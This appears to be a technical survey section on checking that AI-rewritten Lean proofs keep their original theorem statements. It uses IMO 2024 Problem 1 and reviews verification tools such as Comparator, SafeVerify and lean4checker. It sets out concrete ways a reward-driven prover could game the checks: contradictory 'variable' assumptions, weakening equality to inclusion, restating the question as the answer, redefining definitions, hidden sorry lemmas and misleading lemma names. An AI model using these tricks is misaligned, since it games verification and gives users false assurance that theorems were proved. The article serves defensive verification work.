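Replacing a theorem's statement with a stronger or equivalent one preserves the original result, but it can break other code. If a proof never uses one of the theorem's assumptions, removing that assumption makes the theorem stronger, and a library reviewer may well ask for the change. Any later proof that supplies the assumption will then stop compiling. Requiring the identical statement avoids this problem but rejects some good changes.

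### Four ways to weaken an olympiad theorem

Problem 1 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which AlphaProof solved, has a short statement with several parts that a rewrite could alter. It asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum

$$\lfloor\alpha\rfloor+\lfloor2\alpha\rfloor+\cdots+\lfloor n\alpha\rfloor$$

is a multiple of n, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to a whole number. The official solutions from the IMO (2024) give the answer in two halves: every even integer has this property, and no other real number does.

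The first half takes one line. If α = 2k for an integer k, the sum is 2k(1 + 2 + … + n) = kn(n + 1), a multiple of n.

For the second half, we can assume −1 < α ≤ 1, because adding an even integer to α changes the sum by a multiple of n. We then need to show that only α = 0 works. If 0 < α < 1, let n be the first number for which nα ≥ 1. Every earlier term is 0 and the last is 1, so the sum is 1, which is not a multiple of n because n is at least 2. If −1 < α < 0, let n be the first number for which nα < −1. The earlier terms are all −1 and the last is −2, so the sum is −(n + 1), which is not a multiple of n either. If α = 1, the condition fails at n = 2, where the sum is 3.

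Going by what Floris van Doorn and Wieser wrote on the Lean forum, AlphaProof's theorem looked roughly like this:

```lean
theorem imo_2024_p1 :
    {α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n →
      (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋} =
    {α : ℝ | ∃ k : ℤ, Even k ∧ α = k} := by
```

The first set contains every α with the required property (∣ means "divides"), and the second contains the even integers. The theorem is that the two sets are equal.

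Suppose a rewrite adds the assumption that α is an integer. The theorem then only distinguishes even integers from odd ones and leaves open whether 1/2 or π has the property. The proof becomes easy because the case n = 2 now requires 3α to be even, so α must be even. The correct answer still appears in the theorem, so a skimming reader could easily miss the change.

A contradictory assumption is worse, since anything follows from it. The assumption doesn't even have to be in the theorem's own text. Rute (2025) warned that an AI could make a proof look believable by putting inconsistent variables before the theorem, though he said that tricks of this sort had been rare so far. In current versions of Lean, two lines are enough:

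```lean
variable (h : (0 : ℕ) = 1)
include h
```

Every theorem below these lines in the same part of the file now assumes that 0 = 1, so its proof can start from that contradiction.

Replacing the equals sign with ⊆ ("is contained in") keeps only half of the answer. The theorem is then that every solution is an even integer, but some even integers might not be solutions. Replacing it with ⊇ ("contains") keeps the other half, that every even integer is a solution, which has a one-line proof. Rewarding short proofs would favor that version.

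The third change is to write the question in place of the answer. If the answer set is a copy of the set in the question, the theorem only states that a set equals itself, and the tactic `rfl` proves it. In *The set of all even numbers*, a forum thread that AaronHu (2024) opened, Mario Carneiro asked what had prevented AlphaProof from doing this. Eric Wieser replied by asking what prevents a human contestant from doing the same. A human marker would give such an answer no credit, but Lean accepts it.

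Carneiro's question arose because AlphaProof had to find the answer itself. Google DeepMind (2024) explained that the system proposes candidate answers and then tries to prove or disprove each one. Its designers did place some limits on what it could write in the blank. Otherwise, it could have written `Int`, the name of the type of integers. Lean would then have compared two types instead of two sets of numbers, and Wieser said this claim would be neither provable nor disprovable.

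Joseph Myers pointed out in the same thread that fully automatic marking is difficult for problem 1, because there are several reasonable ways to describe the even integers. Problems 2 and 6 are easier, since their answers, the pair (1, 1) and the number 2, have an obvious simplest form. Jason Rute suggested having a language model judge whether an answer is specific enough, but only for answers whose proofs Lean has already accepted.

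A rewriting system has the advantage of starting from a proof that already contains the answer, so it can treat that answer, here the even integers, as part of the statement and forbid any change to it. But it has to compare the rewrite with the solved theorem, because the answer is still blank in the original problem file.

The fourth change leaves the theorem's text exactly as it was. Myers, in *International Mathematical Olympiad 2024, Problem 1*, wrote the problem with the answer in a separate definition. With the answer filled in and different names for the theorem and its variables, it looks like this:

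```lean
abbrev solutionSet : Set ℝ := {x | ∃ k : ℤ, Even k ∧ x = k}

theorem problem_one (x : ℝ) :
    x ∈ solutionSet ↔
    ∀ m : ℕ, 0 < m → (m : ℤ) ∣ ∑ j ∈ Finset.Icc 1 m, ⌊j * x⌋ := by
```

A rewrite could redefine `solutionSet` as the set of all x that satisfy the condition in the last line. The theorem would then be true by definition, even though its text would be unchanged.

AlphaProof's version avoids this risk because it uses no definitions from outside Mathlib. But *IMO Lean formalization conventions* recommends separate definitions where appropriate, and criticises the AlphaProof statements for artificially turning local definitions into assumptions. It argues that a practical AI prover will often have to work with files that contain their own definitions. A rewriter will too, and most research projects have many such definitions.

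### Testing that the statement has not changed

Kevin Buzzard's Xena Project post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out four questions to ask before believing AI-written Lean code: whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the standard axioms, and whether a second kernel accepts it.

The hardest part of checking a formal proof can be confirming that its statement matches the intended theorem. Buzzard's example of a simple mistake is stating Fermat's Last Theorem as aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c, including 0, whenever n is at least 3. This is false when a, b and c are all 0, and someone who knows Lean will notice the mistake quickly. The statement in Axiom Math's proof of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard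 had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

Liehr and colleagues used a game to train people in their field to read statements. They asked a language model for two Lean versions of a theorem, one from Mathlib and one with a subtle error, and tried to work out which was which.

A rewriting system only has to establish that the 5,600 lines of definitions are the same as before, which a program can check. This is easier than answering Buzzard's first question, whether the definitions capture the right mathematics. But a rewrite that passes this check will also keep any mistake in the original. For example, a theorem with contradictory assumptions, like the one in ProofOptimizer's training data, will still have them after the rewrite.

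One way to make the comparison is to store a copy of the original statement where the model can't edit it, and to require the rewritten theorem to prove that copy. For `flip_and` the stored file could contain:

```lean
theorem original (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  Rewrite.flip_and p q h
```

One way to check a rewrite is to state the original theorem again and prove it by calling the rewritten one. Lean reports an error if the rewritten theorem needs an extra assumption or proves a weaker conclusion. A stronger theorem can pass, sometimes with a little extra code to derive the original from it.

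This test is not fully reliable because the stored file imports the rewritten one, and any new notation or altered definitions there might change how Lean interprets the stored text. *lean eval*, a benchmark for provers, addresses this with two protected files, one containing the statement and the other a fixed bridge to the solver's proof. A separate tool, Comparator, then compares them.

The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, built *Comparator* for a series of AI mathematics competitions. *Comparator* takes a trusted "challenge" file with the required theorem and a "solution" file with the same theorem and a proof. The challenge usually has `sorry` as its proof, but it can have any proof, so the original machine-found proof can serve as the challenge and the rewrite as the solution.

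Comparator compares statements after Lean has elaborated them, which means replacing notation with what it stands for and filling in everything the author left implicit. For example, the assumption 0 = 1 from the `variable` line becomes a visible part of the theorem. Comparator checks that the theorem and every definition it uses, directly or indirectly, are the same in both files. This catches the redefined `solutionSet`, which comparing the elaborated theorems alone would miss because both versions refer to the set by the same name.

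Users can mark definitions in Comparator as blanks for the solver to fill in. Comparator then checks their type but not their content, and its documentation warns that a solver can often exploit this. In the documentation's example, the question is whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and a solver "answers" with the Riemann hypothesis itself, as in Carneiro's example. Such answers need a further check, possibly by a person. There is no reason to leave any definition blank when checking a rewrite.

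*SafeVerify* makes a similar comparison, and PutnamBench's organisers have used it to check some entries on their leaderboard. It checks that each declaration in the original file has a match in the new file with the same name, kind and type. For definitions it also compares the content, unless the original definition depends on `sorry`. This exception can be wider than a user expects, because a complete definition g that calls an unfinished definition f also depends on `sorry`, so the new file may change the content of both.

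SafeVerify's strictness makes some refactoring awkward. If a rewrite merges two nearly identical lemmas, one of the old names disappears and SafeVerify reports a missing declaration. Comparator checks only the theorems the user lists, so a rewrite can reorganise the helper lemmas freely. A SafeVerify user can get similar freedom by reducing the original file to the main theorem and the definitions it needs.

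### Axioms, unfinished lemmas and a clean recheck

A rewrite can keep the statement and still fail to prove it. Lean's editor shows a blue double tick beside a theorem when the kernel has accepted its proof. But according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the tick appears even if a lemma that the proof depends on contains `sorry`. This matters for systems like Proof-Refactor, which first writes its helper lemmas with `sorry` and proves them later, because the main theorem gets its tick even if one of them stays unproved.

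The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. A normal proof uses at most three, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, which are standard parts of Lean's logic. The list also includes `sorryAx` if the proof relies on an unfinished lemma, and it includes any axiom the model has declared and used.

The list also shows whether a proof relies on native evaluation, in which Lean compiles a calculation, runs it as an ordinary program and accepts the result without the kernel checking each step. This can be much faster than a normal proof, so a system that rewards speed might favor it. The statement stays the same, but the evidence for it is weaker because it also depends on Lean's compiler being correct. In recent versions of Lean, each of these calculations adds an axiom with `_native` in its name. SafeVerify rejects these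 proofs.

Checking the rewrite against a list of permitted axioms, as Comparator does, is better than requiring its axioms to match the original's exactly, which can cause false alarms. *The Footprint Moved*, an article on the site Artificial Wasteland, describes a one-line proof about even numbers that uses two of the three standard axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and all three in Lean 4.36.0. The file is identical, but the newer Lean finds a different library proof of a fact the proof needs.

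The table shows which checks detect each of the changes described so far, assuming the system compares the rewrite with the solved theorem, including its answer.

| Change | Compare the theorem's text | Compare elaborated theorems | Also compare definitions | List axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New assumption in the theorem | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| New assumption from a `variable` line | No | Yes | Yes | No |
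| Equality replaced by inclusion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Question written as the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| `solutionSet` redefined | No | No | Yes | No |
| `sorry` in a helper lemma | No | No | No | Yes |

All these checks assume that Lean itself is working normally. Lean code can run programs while it compiles, and such a program could in principle add a theorem without sending it to the kernel. lean4checker guards against this by reading the compiled file and passing its proofs through the kernel again. It doesn't compare the theorem with an earlier version, so it can't replace the other checks.

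A program that runs during compilation could also tamper with the files used for the comparison. Comparator therefore compiles the solution in a sandbox that limits where the program can write, and checks the result outside the sandbox. Its guarantee holds only if nobody has already compiled the solution on the same system without protection, because that could have altered the challenge file. A rewriting agent compiles its own code hundreds of times, so the trusted copy of the original should be stored from the start where the agent can't modify it.

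These precautions are reasonable even when a model is only tidying a proof. The Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, along with code written to deceive, and recommends Comparator whenever a proof might be malicious. This makes sense even if the model has no intention to deceive, because training or repeated search that rewards a high score may well find a loophole that raises it.

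Buzzard's fourth question is about using a second kernel to guard against faults in the first. Lean's kernel has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let it accept an invalid proof. The post-mortem appeared in August 2026. Comparator can check a proof with several independently written kernels, so an invalid proof would have to exploit a fault in every one to be accepted. The kernels differ in small ways. Breitner and Hanson (2026) discussed a test in which the nanoda kernel accepted a "theorem" whose statement was not a proposition. Breitner called the case borderline because nobody could use it to prove something false.

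Rechecking very large proofs also takes a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine soon ran out of memory. Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

### What each rewriting system lets the model change

The rewriting systems differ in how much of the file the model can edit, and the more it can edit, the more ways the statement could change.

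| System | What can change | What keeps the statement the same |
|---|---|---|
| ImProver | The proof | The task takes the theorem as given, and Lean checks the new proof |
| ProofOptimizer | The proof of one theorem at a time | The task fixes the statement, and Lean checks the new proof |
| Lean Refactor | The proof | The task is to shorten a proof of a given theorem, and Lean checks the result |
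| LeanPolish | Tactics and facts inside a proof, by fixed rules | The rules edit only the proof, and Lean checks each edit |
| ImProver 2 | The proof | The checker receives the original theorem and its surroundings as fixed inputs |
| Milikic and colleagues | The proof, including facts stated inside it | A separate program checks that the statement is unchanged and tests the proof in its original surroundings |
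| Proof-Refactor | The proof, plus new declarations | The task fixes the statement and all existing declarations, and Lean checks the file |
| Ilin and Nugent's clean-up | Everything except the main statement | People wrote the statement, using only Mathlib's definitions |
| Sphere-packing clean-up | Potentially the whole project | Maintainers checked the definitions that the theorem uses |

If a model writes only the proof, a program can attach it to a stored copy of the theorem, so the model never retypes the statement. Ahuja and colleagues define the task for ImProver 2 this way. Their checker takes the surrounding file, the theorem and the proof, and the model supplies only the proof.

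The model that Milikic and colleagues used returns both the theorem and its proof, so their program has to compare the returned statement with the original. They tell the model that a changed statement scores zero, and they forbid new imports, options and declarations, any of which could affect how Lean interprets the theorem. The program keeps its record of successful checks outside the folder that the model can edit.

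Their program also guards against circular proofs of the unchanged statement. The original theorem is already in the library, so the shortest "new" proof would be to cite it by name. To prevent this, the program rejects any check in which the code before the proof already contains the theorem.

Proof-Refactor needs more care because its agent edits a whole file. Fu and colleagues forbid changes to existing declarations, which rules out redefining `solutionSet`, but an addition can also change what a theorem means. Suppose the theorem uses Mathlib's `Even` and is in a namespace, a section of the file whose names share a prefix. If the agent adds its own `Even` to that namespace, Lean will interpret the theorem using the new definition, even though the theorem's text and Mathlib's definition are unchanged. Comparing elaborated statements would reveal the difference.

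Lean Refactor Arena chose theorems whose text is identical in several versions of a project, but their statements may still differ because the library definitions they use may change between versions. These differences are probably harmless in nearly all cases, since Mathlib's reviewers approve changes to its definitions, but a careful comparison would treat each version separately.

Library clean-up is the hardest case, because a good one may have to replace a definition that the main theorem uses. Comparator would reject that change even if the new definition were equivalent and better. The maintainers can move the old definitions from the library to a separate file, prove there that they agree with the new ones, and derive the old theorem from the new one. Comparator can check that derivation against the original statement, and after the check nobody needs to maintain the separate file.

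Some figures are available for proof generation, where an AI writes a formal proof to accompany a written result. Buzzard reports that about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, or 13%, have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that some of the formal proofs were simply unfinished. In one case, the paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open problem since 1960, but the main Lean theorem corresponds to one of the paper's corollaries. Artificial Wasteland found that thirteen statements on its pages were stronger than what its Lean files proved, even though six kernels accepted all 26 files. Both figures compare Lean code with prose, so they do not measure how often rewriting changes a formal statement. A rewriting system could easily record that rate, because SafeVerify reports changed theorems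 and changed definitions as separate kinds of failure.

### Names, comments and helper lemmas

A rewrite can pass every one of these checks and still mislead its readers. Suppose a model tidies the proof of problem 1 and adds this helper lemma:

```lean
/-- No real number except an even integer has the property. -/
lemma only_even_integers (k : ℤ) (hk : Even k) (n : ℕ) :
    (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊(i : ℝ) * k⌋ := by ...
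```

The lemma proves the easy half of the answer, that even integers have the property, but its name and comment describe the hard half. The lemma is true, and the main proof may use it correctly. Lean ignores comments and treats the name as an arbitrary label. Comparator and SafeVerify use names only to match declarations between the two files. They would detect a new name for the main theorem, even a better one, but not that a new lemma's name is wrong.

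The same problem can affect a main result. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can define a complicated statement and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, whatever it means. For a famous problem, readers can look for the statement in Mathlib, whose maintainers have checked it, but a helper lemma from a rewriting system usually has no reference version.

Rewriting makes accurate names and comments more important. In AlphaProof's original proof of problem 6, most facts were named `this`, so a reader had to look at the code to learn anything. After a clean-up, a reader may read only the names and comments, which is much of the point of cleaning up the proof. A mistake in a comment that Proof-Refactor's agent adds would not cause an error.

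Comparing the rewrite with the original can't show whether a new helper lemma is useful, because the original doesn't contain it. A program can find lemmas that nothing else uses, but such a lemma may be worth keeping, like the result about modular forms that Gauss's clean-up deleted and Birkbeck wanted back. An LLM judge like Proof-Refactor's can estimate a lemma's usefulness. It could also compare each name and comment with the formal statement beside it, much as Rute suggested for olympiad answers. The judge would sometimes be wrong, but its mistakes couldn't make a false theorem pass, since Lean would still check the proof.
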